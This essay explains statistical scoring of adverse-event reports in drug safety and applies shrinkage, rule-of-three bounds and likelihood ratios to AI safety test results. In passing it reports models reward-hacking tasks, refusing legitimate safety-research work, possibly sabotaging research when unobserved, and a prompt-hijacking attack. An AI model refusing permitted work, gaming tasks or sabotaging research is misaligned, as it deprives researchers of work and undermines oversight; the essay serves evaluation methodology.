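A trial of a few thousand patients can easily miss a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000, so regulators keep collecting information after a drug goes on sale. Doctors, patients and companies report cases in which they suspect that a drug has harmed someone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in its white paper *Data Mining at FDA* that it received about two million reports a year for all products. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* counted 18.3 million distinct reports in the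 agency's drug database between July 2009 and September 2025.

Each report names at least one drug and one event, such as a rash or a seizure. Thousands of drugs and thousands of events make millions of possible pairs, far more than staff can investigate, so regulators need to decide which to look at first. In *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), the statistician William DuMouchel pointed out that most pairs have zero or one report, while a few have thousands.

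### The expected count

Take drug X and event Y in an invented database of one million reports:

| | Event Y | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 3 | b = 997 | 1,000 |
| Other drugs | c = 97 | d = 998,903 | 999,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Event Y appears in 100 of the million reports. If it had nothing to do with drug X, it should appear in about the same share of the drug's 1,000 reports. The expected count is therefore

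E = (a + b)(a + c) / (a + b + c + d)

or 0.1. The observed count, N, is 3, so the raw ratio N/E is 30. Specialists call a score of this kind a disproportionality score, because it measures how far a pair's reports are out of proportion to the rest of the database.

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is nearly the same thing:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

It is 31 here, which is slightly higher than N/E because it compares drug X only with the other drugs, whereas E also counts drug X's own reports.

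*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual screening rule, which flags a pair if the PRR is at least 2, the chi-square value is at least 4 and there are at least three reports. The rule checks an effect size, a significance score and a count separately. It doesn't rank the pairs it flags, so someone with 500 of them still has to choose which measure to sort them by.

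### Two pairs, ranked in opposite orders

Suppose a second pair, a common drug and a common complaint, has 300 reports against an expected 150. Its raw ratio is only 2, compared with 30 for the three-report pair. The chi-square value, when the drug and the event each make up a small part of the database, is close to

(N − E)² / E

which gives 84 for the three-report pair and 150 for the 300-report pair. The order reverses, as it did for models A and B.

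This also happens in real data. *A real-world pharmacovigilance study of FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) events* examined reports on Definity, a contrast agent for ultrasound scans. Agonal respiration, the gasping that can precede death, had six reports, an odds ratio of 213 and a chi-square value of 1,204. Back pain had 1,979 reports, with a lower odds ratio of 49 but a higher chi-square value of 77,728.

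Neither order works well for deciding what to investigate. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, argue that a pattern matters in practice only if it departs substantially from expectation, and that a significance test alone cannot separate the size of a departure from the amount of data behind it. But sorting by the raw ratio fills the top of the list with chance results. If a pair's expected count is 0.1, the probability of three or more reports by chance is about 0.00015. Among 100,000 such pairs with no real connection, about 15 would still reach three reports, each with a ratio of 30 or more.

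DuMouchel's solution was to shrink the ratios. The method treats each pair's true ratio, λ, as one draw from the distribution of true ratios across the whole database. Most drugs do not cause most events, so most values of λ are near 1, and a ratio of 30 from three reports is more likely to be a lucky draw than a true 30. In the simplest version, the observed count follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of rare events) with mean λE, and λ follows a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, with both of its parameters set to 1. The average of the updated distribution for λ is then

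shrunken ratio = (N + 1) / (E + 1)

The formula adds one observed report and one expected report to every pair. The result is a weighted average of the raw ratio and 1, with a weight of E/(E + 1) on the raw ratio. That weight is 9% for the three-report pair and 99% for the 300-report pair, so the ratio of 30 falls to 3.6 and the ratio of 2 barely changes.

DuMouchel's full version mixes two gamma curves and fits the mixture's five adjustable numbers to the whole database. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, because the starting belief about λ comes from the data, not the analyst. The resulting estimate is the empirical Bayes geometric mean, or EBGM. The EB05 is the value that the true ratio exceeds with 95% probability, if the model is right. According to Cutroneo and colleagues, analysts usually flag a pair when the EB05 is at least 2.

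Another common score, the information component (IC), is the base-2 logarithm of N/E, so 0 means no excess and each extra point means a doubling of that ratio. Analysts often shrink it too. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, for example, adds 0.5 to both N and E before taking the logarithm, then subtracts an amount that depends on N to get the lower end of a 95% interval, the IC025. Analysts usually flag a pair if its IC025 is above 0.

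| | 3 reports, 0.1 expected | 300 reports, 150 expected |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio | 30 | 2 |
| Chi-square value | 84 | 150 |
| Raw IC | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Shrunken ratio, (N + 1)/(E + 1) | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 5% lower bound of the shrunken ratio | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Shrunken IC | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| IC025 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

Both pairs pass the PRR rule and the IC rule, but neither has a lower bound as high as 2 in this simple version. Every estimate of the ratio, shrunken or not, ranks the three-report pair higher, while both lower bounds and chi-square rank the 300-report pair higher.

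### A lower bound also depends on the amount of data

A lower bound looks like an effect size because it is in the same units, but it is a combined score. The next table keeps the raw ratio at 2 and changes only the number of reports:

| Reports / expected | Shrunken ratio | 5% lower bound | Chi-square value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 20 / 10 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 300 / 150 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 150 |
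| 3,000 / 1,500 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1,500 |

Sorting these four pairs by lower bound would put the pair with the most reports at the top, although the observed excess is the same in all four. The number of reports still affects the lower bound much less than chi-square, because the lower bound levels off just below 2 while chi-square keeps growing as reports accumulate. The lower bound is nearly an effect size when there are many reports, but it mostly reflects the lack of data when there are few.

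The same applies to failure rates. Suppose one model fails 2 of 10 tests (20%) and another fails 80 of 1,000 (8%). The lower ends of their Wilson intervals are 5.7% and 6.5%, so a ranking by lower end puts the second model first. That order is useful for judging which model has been more firmly shown to have a high failure rate, but not for judging which might be most dangerous, because the upper ends are 51% and 10%. A tester deciding which model to run the next 100 tests on should look at the upper ends.

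Some recent drug-safety papers conflate these uses. *Two decades of prescription opioid-related cardiovascular safety signals* describes the EB05 as the primary measure of signal strength. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists* interprets a higher IC025 as a higher correlation between the drug and the event. Under that interpretation, the association in the last row of the table above would be much stronger than the one in the first row, even though the two rows differ only in the number of reports.

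It also helps to check that a score described as "shrunken" has actually been shrunk. The Definity study lists an EBGM of 203 for the six reports of agonal respiration. A chi-square value of 1,204 from six reports implies an expected count of about 0.03 and a raw ratio of about 203, so the listed EBGM is just the raw ratio. On the FDA's chart of its own data, pairs with ten reports needed a raw ratio of around 100 to get an EBGM above 5. The simple formula, (N + 1)/(E + 1), would have given about 7 for agonal respiration and 40 for back pain, which reverses the study's order. The study's lower limits for the IC also cannot reflect the amount of data, because they lie about 1.7 below the estimate whether a row has 3 reports or 1,979. *Data mining and safety analysis of dual orexin receptor antagonists (DORAs)* even gives the raw ratio as its formula for the EBGM.

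### Why small samples supply the extremes

Raw ratios cause the same trouble outside drug safety. Tsutakawa, Shoop and Marienfeld (1985), in *Empirical bayes estimation of cancer mortality rates*, note that death rates for particular cancers vary widely from city to city, mainly because most cities are small or moderate in size and record few such deaths. In a town where half a death a year is expected, a single death puts the rate at twice the expected level, and a year with no deaths puts it at zero.

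Suppose 200 AI models all have a true failure rate of 5%, and half are tested 10 times each and half 1,000 times. Among the models with 10 tests, about 60 will have no failures and about nine will have an observed failure rate of 20% or more. Nearly all the models with 1,000 tests will have observed rates between 3% and 7%. If the models are ranked by observed failure rate, those at the top and bottom will therefore all be models with only 10 tests.

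Selecting only significant results leaves this bias in place and can add another. A model with a true failure rate of 6%, tested 100 times against a 3% baseline, reaches significance only about 39% of the time. When it does, the average observed rate is 8.4%. A reader who sees only the significant results would conclude that the model fails 2.8 times as often as the baseline, when the true ratio is 2. With 1,000 tests, almost every result would be significant, so there would be hardly any exaggeration.

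The simplest remedy is to retest the models that looked bad and use only the new results to estimate how bad they are. The luck that got those models selected doesn't affect the new results. Shrinkage makes a similar correction without new tests. It lowers high estimates, most of all those from small batteries. If the assumed distribution of true rates is about right, the correction is too, however the analyst chose which results to look at.

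### How well the scores find real side effects

The FDA lists several successes for data mining. DuMouchel's method by itself produced the first signal that young children were having fever-related seizures after the 2010–11 version of the flu vaccine Fluzone. Staff had set the threshold for a signal in advance. Data mining also found unusual levels of liver damage among users of Hydroxycut, a weight-loss supplement. When investigators read the patients' clinical records, the timing was consistent with the supplement causing the damage, and most cases had no other apparent cause. The maker voluntarily recalled the supplement in May 2009 and later reformulated it.

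Sprint Fidelis leads, the wires that connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart, are another example. Traditional methods detected reports of fractured wires and needless shocks in January 2007. A later analysis of the same database found that data mining could have flagged the problem ten months earlier, in March 2006. But analysts have an advantage when they already know the answer, and none of these cases shows how many false alarms the same threshold would have produced.

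There is little good evidence on how often signals turn out to be real side effects. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, say that later published research corroborates only a small minority of signals. Most of the others have not been proven false, since researchers often never follow them up. A high score is at most a reason to read the case reports, and much of the work is in reading them.

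For screening, the choice of formula may matter less than the choice of threshold. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* summarises the European PROTECT project, which compared methods of signal detection. PROTECT found that, for a given threshold, regulators can choose a statistic mainly by how easy it is to use and interpret. A lower threshold catches problems earlier but gives staff more false leads. Dividing reports by patients' age and country also improved performance. The choice of statistic is therefore less of a concern for an office that checks every flagged pair, but the statistics can still disagree on which pair is worst, as the worked comparison shows.

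### Why a reporting ratio is not a relative risk

A PRR of 10 does not mean that a drug makes an event ten times as likely, because the reports don't include how many people took the drug or how many had the event without anyone reporting it. The denominator is instead the drug's other reports, and this can produce strange results.

Suppose drugs P and Q each have a million users and 100 reports of liver injury. P has few other side effects and 1,000 reports in total. Q also causes rashes and headaches and has 10,000 reports. Liver injury therefore makes up 10% of the reports for P and 1% of those for Q. If it makes up 1% of reports on other drugs, P has a PRR of 10 and Q has a PRR of 1. The screen would miss Q because its many reports of other side effects lower its PRR, even though the two drugs are equally likely to lead to a report of liver injury.

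Publicity and reporting habits distort the ratio further. The editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* says that a disproportionality estimate reflects the reporting process as much as the drug. Some researchers have found that these scores correlate with relative risks from trials and other studies. But Cutroneo and colleagues call the correlation weak, and Fusaroli and colleagues say it tends to be inflated and varies greatly between drugs and types of reaction.

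Many published papers ignore this. In one review cited in *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024), more than 66% of papers over-interpreted their results, for example by claiming causation or calculating risks from reports alone. In response, 34 specialists from universities, companies and regulators drew up READUS-PV, a 14-item checklist for publishing such analyses. Under the checklist, authors should present all their results with intervals and make clear that this kind of analysis cannot by itself prove causation or measure how often an event occurs. Fusaroli and colleagues also advise against using the scores on their own to compare the safety of drugs. It is not known whether the checklist will reduce false alarms, and *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* calls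 that benefit speculative.

The FDA has nevertheless compared two drugs in this way. Doctors had used propylthiouracil and methimazole interchangeably for decades to treat children with Graves' disease, an overactive thyroid. Propylthiouracil had higher scores for severe liver injury, and its intervals did not overlap methimazole's. Doctors now largely reserve propylthiouracil for women in early pregnancy. The comparison was more defensible than most, partly because doctors gave both drugs to similar patients for the same disease. Specialists also already expected liver damage from propylthiouracil, although they were surprised that methimazole appeared safer.

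### Shrinking failure rates in AI tests

AI testers have an advantage over drug regulators because they know how many tests they ran. A shrunken failure rate from a test battery therefore estimates an actual failure rate, whereas a shrunken ratio from drug reports is still only a ratio of reports.

Suppose a tester divides harmful requests into many categories and wants a failure rate for each. If m is the average rate across categories, the shrunken estimate is

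( k + s·m ) / ( n + s )

where s is the strength of the shrinkage, measured in tests. It is as if each category started with s extra tests that failed at the average rate. The tester can estimate s from the results. Suppose the average is 5%, each of the existing categories has 100 tests, and their observed rates have a standard deviation of 4 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Variances add, so the true rates must have a standard deviation of about √(4² − 2.2²), or 3.3 points. If V is the variance of the true rates,

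s = m(1 − m) / V − 1

comes to roughly 40. The more alike the categories really are, the smaller V is and the stronger the shrinkage.

With s at 40, two new categories with the same observed failure rate of 30% can get different estimates. One with 3 failures in 10 tests gets (3 + 2)/(10 + 40), or 10%, while one with 60 failures in 200 tests gets (60 + 2)/(200 + 40), or 26%.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built software for a more general version. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe models in which answers belong to questions, questions to subdomains and subdomains to domains, with information shared at each level. The score for one group of questions therefore shifts the estimates for related groups. The calculation works with log-odds, the logarithm of passes per failure, because they have no upper or lower limit.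 In the simplest case, the number of correct answers in domain j follows

correctⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ), with log-odds(pⱼ) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Here μ is the typical log-odds across domains and σ is how much domains differ. The software estimates both along with the domain scores. A small σ means strong shrinkage, so σ has the same role as V in the formula for s.

The examples in *HiBayES* measure ability rather than safety, but the arithmetic is the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. A conventional test of the difference gave a t-value, which is similar to a z-score, of 27.3. That number is hard to interpret, and with samples this large a much smaller difference would also have been significant. The hierarchical model gives 47% correct for coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%), which makes the gap of about 37 points easy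 to see.

The model also accounts for the unequal numbers of questions in the two domains. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because more than four-fifths of them are answers to reasoning questions. Luettgau and colleagues' overall estimate instead lies midway between the estimates for the two domains.

A t-value is a poor guide to the size of a difference, as a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o shows. GPT-4o did better on both DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems, and BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions. The t-values were close, at 6.0 and 5.2, but the intervals in *HiBayES* centre on a gap of 13 points for DS-1000 and only 5 points for BoolQ. BoolQ has more than three times as many questions, which offset most of the effect of its smaller gap on the t-value.

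The framework's equivalence rule should not be copied, because two models can satisfy it when the tester knows almost nothing about one of them. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that two models perform equivalently if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one model fails 60 of 1,000 tests and another fails 1 of 10. If the tester assumes nothing beforehand about the second model's rate, its interval runs from about 2% to 41%. This contains the first model's interval of roughly 5% to 8%, so the models would count as equivalent. An equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance avoids this mistake.

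### Can shrinkage hide a dangerous outlier?

Shrinkage assumes that an unusual result is probably a fluke, which may be the wrong assumption to make about safety. On the FDA's chart, a single report with a raw ratio of 10,000 gets an EBGM near 1, and it would get the same score if it described the first victim of a real and deadly reaction. The category with 3 failures in 10 tests raises the same worry. Its exact interval runs from 7% to 65% before shrinkage, but from 3% to 20% afterwards, so a true failure rate as high as the observed 30% is very unlikely under the model.

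The assumption behind the shrinkage can also be stronger than it looks. In the example with coding and reasoning, Luettgau and colleagues' starting belief about σ, which they describe as mild, favours values around 0.1 or less. Near a score of 50%, a σ of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of about 2.5 points. The real gap was about 37 points, and thousands of answers were enough to outweigh the starting belief. With only 20 questions in each domain, and scores of 9 and 17, a rough calculation from the same equations puts the two estimates within a few points of each other.

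Luettgau and colleagues defend such starting beliefs against critics by arguing that analysts state them openly, so others can challenge them. They also recommend checking what results the beliefs imply before looking at the data. This is sound advice, and here the check would show that the model's starting beliefs imply that the domains are very similar. A safety tester should also rerun the analysis with a weaker assumption and publish both results if they differ.

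A better starting distribution can solve part of the problem. DuMouchel mixed two gamma curves instead of using one, which lets most pairs cluster together while a few are very different. The failure-rate example can also use a mixture. Suppose 95% of categories follow the distribution used above, with an average of 5% and a strength of 40 tests, while the other 5% are equally likely to have any failure rate from 0 to 100%.

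| Failures / tests | Observed rate | Estimate with one group | Estimate with the mixture | Probability that the category is an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 10 | 30% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 30 / 100 | 30% | 23% | 30% | 92% |

With 10 tests, the mixture still shrinks the estimate by half, but it also gives a one-in-five probability that something is seriously wrong. With 100 tests, it gives a probability close to 1 that the category is an exception, and it barely shrinks the estimate. The ordinary version still shrinks the estimate down towards an average that does not apply to the category.

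Luettgau and colleagues found a related problem with GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. The agents usually passed a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt. A model that gave each task its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, fitted the results better than one that did not. A beta distribution can put most of its weight near 0 and 1, so a task that agents always fail is not treated as an outlier. Safety results may well show a similar pattern, since METR found some tasks that o3 nearly always hacked and many that it never hacked.

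However, no distribution can recover a danger from one observation, so drug regulators don't rely on the score alone. They also keep lists of designated medical events, which Cutroneo and colleagues describe as rare, serious reactions that, when they occur, are very often caused by a drug. One example is the heart-rhythm disorder torsade de pointes. For these events, a handful of reports can justify a close look at each patient's history. An AI tester can do the same by naming the gravest failures before the evaluation starts and having a person read every instance, however low the shrunken rate. If 3 of 10 prompts in some category draw out usable instructions for a weapon, the shrunken estimate of 10% is a reason to run another 90 prompts, but a person also needs to read the three transcripts that day.

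## No failures found: comparing clean results from batteries of different sizes

Models often pass every test for the gravest failures, which leaves no failure transcripts to read. Most of the statistics described so far are of little use for these clean results. The estimated failure rate, k/n, is 0 whether the model passed ten tests or ten thousand. The exact p-value against the 3% baseline is always 1, because it adds up the probabilities of zero or more failures, which covers every possible outcome.

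A clean model also can't serve as the reference for a relative risk, as with GPT-5's zero in CAISI's phishing test. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists the usual workarounds, which include reporting only the risk difference and adding a small amount to the counts, known as a continuity correction. Suppose one model fails 12 of 100 tests and another fails none of 100. Adding half a failure and half a pass to each model's results gives a relative risk of 25, but adding one failure and one pass gives 13. If the clean model had passed all of 1,000 tests, the half-and-half correction would give about 250. The risk difference is a better choice here. With 100 tests each, it is 12 points, and Newcombe's method gives an interval of 5.8 to 19.8 points without any correction.

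### Intervals with no width

For a clean battery, the Wald interval has no width at all. The bootstrap, which draws repeatedly from the observed results to see how much the estimate varies, has the same problem, since there are no failures to draw. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova show intervals collapsing in this way on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using tools. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the normal curve for large samples.)

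Bowyer and colleagues also used simulations to measure how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, then simulated batteries of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each one, with 200 batteries of each size. With 100 questions, supposedly 95% intervals based on the normal curve contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely both came close to the stated level at every size. Bowyer and colleagues prefer both to the exact interval, which they consider needlessly wide, but they accept the normal curve for benchmarks with thousands of questions. When the questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model of the groups worked well.

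These simulations provide little evidence about rare failures. Only about one simulated model in a hundred would have had a failure rate below 1%, and a separate check used fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95%. For a model that fails 1% of the time, direct calculation shows that with 100 tests the Wald interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such batteries have no failures. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contain it 92% of the time, and the exact interval 98%. So the exact interval's extra width is worth having when failures are rare.

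### The rule of three

A model with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact upper bound for a clean result is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The bound is therefore approximately

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised in their 1983 medical article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues wrote that the boom in keyhole surgery had led surgeons to claim zero deaths or even zero complications, and recommended the rule for series of more than 30 patients. For smaller series, the rule gives a bound that is a little too high. With ten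 clean tests, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

The bound is one-sided, with all 5% at the upper end. The two-sided exact intervals used earlier leave 2.5% at each end, which would change the 3 to 3.7. The lower end is zero either way, so a clean result can never rule out a perfectly safe model. Even an occasional failure gives a lower bound only slightly above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when harmful outputs are rare, the exact method needs an enormous number of samples to give a useful lower bound.

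| Failures / tests | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 0 / 520 | 0% | 0.57% |
| 1 / 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.24% |
| 0 / 2,100 | 0% | 0.14% |
| 0 / 10,000 | 0% | 0.03% |

### None in 100 against one in 2,000

Suppose model F passes all of its 100 tests and model G fails one of 2,000. F has the lower observed failure rate, but G's upper bound is much lower, at 0.24% compared with 3.0% for F. A significance test gives the same ranking as the upper bound if we reverse the null hypothesis to "this model fails at least 3% of the time". The p-value is then 0.048 for F and about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ for G.

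None of this shows that G is safer. If F's true failure rate were 0.05%, the rate observed for G, F would still have a 95% chance of passing all 100 tests. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1 for the difference between them. G has had more opportunities to fail. Ranking models with no failures by the upper bound on their failure rate is the same as ranking them by number of tests.

Ranking models by upper bound at least encourages more testing. A developer who wants to announce "no failures" has a reason to run a small battery, because a model that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of passing all 50 tests but less than a 1% chance of passing all 500. Ranking by upper bound removes that advantage. It also lets a model with an occasional failure rank as well as one with none, if it is tested more. A model that fails once needs only about 160 tests to match the upper bound of a model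 that passes all 100 of its tests.

Bowyer and colleagues point out that a Bayesian analysis can give the probability that one model is better than another. For F and G, this probability depends mostly on the prior, which is the analyst's starting belief about failure rates. If the prior treats every failure rate as equally likely, there is a 91% probability that F, the clean model, fails more often than G. With the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, the probability is 72%. If the analyst expects rates of around one in 1,000 and gives that belief the weight of 1,000 earlier tests, it is 54%.

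### An upper bound is a poor estimate

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found the same sensitivity in an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An old X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's rate. Under different starting beliefs commonly called uninformative, the 95% bound ranges from almost zero to 1.8%. With a starting belief centred on the old agent's rate, and a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%, the bound is 0.11% and the average estimate is 0.02%.

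A bound can also mislead when someone uses it as an estimate in another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three's bound is supposed to be cautious, but using it as the test's false-positive rate understated her chance of having the disorder. It gave less than 2%, while the average estimate, which took account of what experts knew about the test, gave about 5%.

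Drug regulators face a milder version of the problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance uses 3/n to assign a frequency to some side effects that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale, which can make an effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is.

Comparing a clean result's upper bound with another model's observed rate is unfair for the same reason. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, proposes estimating the rate as 2/(5n) when n trials produce no events, and as k/n when they produce k events. In one example, a hospital had two complications in 500 feeding-tube insertions, or 0.4%, and then none in 125 after changing its procedure. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4% for the new procedure, while the paper's formula gives an estimate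 of 0.32%, which the paper takes to suggest an improvement. But if the complication rate had stayed at 0.4%, there would still have been about a 61% chance of seeing no complications in 125 insertions. The formula avoids an estimate of zero, but the comparison still depends on the number of trials. With only 90 clean insertions, the estimate would have been 0.44%, making the new procedure look worse.

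### How far a clean result should change one's mind

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, treats a clean result as evidence about which of two stated failure rates a model has. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result at the higher rate, p₁, divided by its probability at the lower rate, p₂. For a clean battery it is

likelihood ratio = [ (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂) ]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds that the model has the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds.

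Suppose a developer says that a new model fails 0.05% of the time, half the old model's rate of 0.1%, and the new model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing them all, and one that fails 0.05% of the time has a 77% chance. The clean result is therefore very weak evidence for the developer's claim. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77, so someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 44%.

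The same 520 passes are strong evidence for a failure rate of 0.1% over one of 1%. The likelihood ratio for 1% against 0.1% is 0.009, which reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 110. Readers therefore need to know both rates to interpret a likelihood ratio.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. The table shows the likelihood ratio for each result on 520 prompts, where the lower rate is always half the higher one. A ratio below 1 is evidence for the lower rate.

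| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

When the rates are very low, a clean result is what one would expect from either model, so it carries little information, while a failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. When the rates are higher, a clean result is surprising and therefore informative. To find where the two are equally strong, note that the likelihood ratio is about e^(−np/2) for a clean result, where p is the higher rate, and twice that for one failure. On a logarithmic scale they are equally far from 1 when np equals the logarithm of 2, so

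p ≈ 0.69 / n

or 0.133% for 520 prompts. Above that rate, in Kaur's terms, a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure.

Above a failure rate of about 0.27%, one failure also favours the safer hypothesis, as Kaur notes. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five of 520 prompts, so failing only one suggests a lower rate, and failing none suggests it more strongly. A clean result and a single failure point in opposite directions, with the clean result carrying more weight, only when the rate is between 0.133% and 0.27%. The calculation also concerns only how often a model fails. It can't rule out that the model is able to produce working instructions for a weapon, because one reproducible failure would prove that ability and no number of passes could disprove it.

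The number of clean tests needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the higher and lower rates equally likely. The likelihood ratio must then be at most 0.01 to justify release. Kaur calculates that, if the lower rate is half the higher one, this takes 915 clean tests for a higher rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100 prompts. Kaur concludes that existing suites are adequate for common harms, but that for sufficiently rare ones developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

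### Are the prompts independent and representative?

Kaur's formulas and the rule of three both assume that the tests are roughly independent, but prompts written from a few templates often aren't. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on mathematics questions. Variants of one template had a correlation of 0.74. The standard deviation of a small model's score on 100 questions was 2.7 percentage points when the questions came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

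If the 520 prompts were ten variants each of 52 templates, with the same correlation, they would provide about as much information as 68 independent prompts. The upper bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 4%. But the correlation could also be much lower. Among software tasks from the same project, Qiu found a typical value of 0.037, which would raise the bound only to about 0.8%. (Kaur warns that plugging an effective number of tests into the exact formula gives only a rough answer.)

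We can't tell from a clean battery which figure is closer, because identical results contain no information about how they vary together. The correlation has to be estimated from other models that did fail. Qiu's results suggest that this can work, at least for scores that aren't close to zero. On the software tasks, ten earlier systems were enough to predict, usually to within a few per cent, how much grouping would widen the spread of scores for a typical new system.

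The bound also applies only to tests of the same kind. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, and attackers' requests may be closer to the benchmarks. VentureBeat's report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows the problem more clearly. In a restricted coding environment, a hijacking attack failed in all 200 attempts, which would give an upper bound of 1.5% if the attempts were independent. In a system where the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards.

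Some clean results also include runs in which the model had no real opportunity to fail. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in the role of research assistant at an AI company and found no sabotage of safety research. But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused the work. An open refusal isn't sabotage, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it accepted. If a model refused half of 100 tasks, the result would be no failures in 50, with an upper bound of 5.8% instead of 3.0%. The paper also warns that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, a risk that no number of clean tests would limit.

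### Estimating rates too low to count

Kaur's limit applies to testers who wait for failures to turn up. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make failures happen more often and then correct for having done so. They adjust a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version of it, collect replies from that version and weight each harmful reply by

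probability of the reply from the real model / probability of the reply from the unsafe version

The average of these weights, counting harmless replies as zero, estimates how often the real model would answer harmfully. This is called importance sampling. Suppose the unsafe version answers a request harmfully half the time, and each of those replies is 5,000 times less likely from the real model. The estimate is then 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. A tester who sampled 500 replies from the real model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones, while 500 from the unsafe version would include about 250.

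The researchers checked the method on small open-weight models by also drawing 10,000 replies to each request from the real model. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The large samples also show that a nearly clean result can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. With one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 replies per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%.

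This avoids Kaur's limit for rare replies to a known request, but it helps much less with harmful requests that nobody thought to include. It also requires access to the model's internal activity and reply probabilities, which outside testers of closed models seldom have. If the real model can fail in ways that the unsafe version almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low.

### Limiting one rate or comparing two

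Showing that one model's failure rate is low takes far fewer tests than showing that it is lower than another model's. A clean result on 299 prompts puts the upper bound at 1%. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% between an old model and a new one is much harder, because both will probably fail a few tests and the counts will overlap by chance. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of tests for each model is

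n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to 3,679, the figure Kaur gives. A two-sided test needs 4,670. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance of detecting the fall is only 23%.

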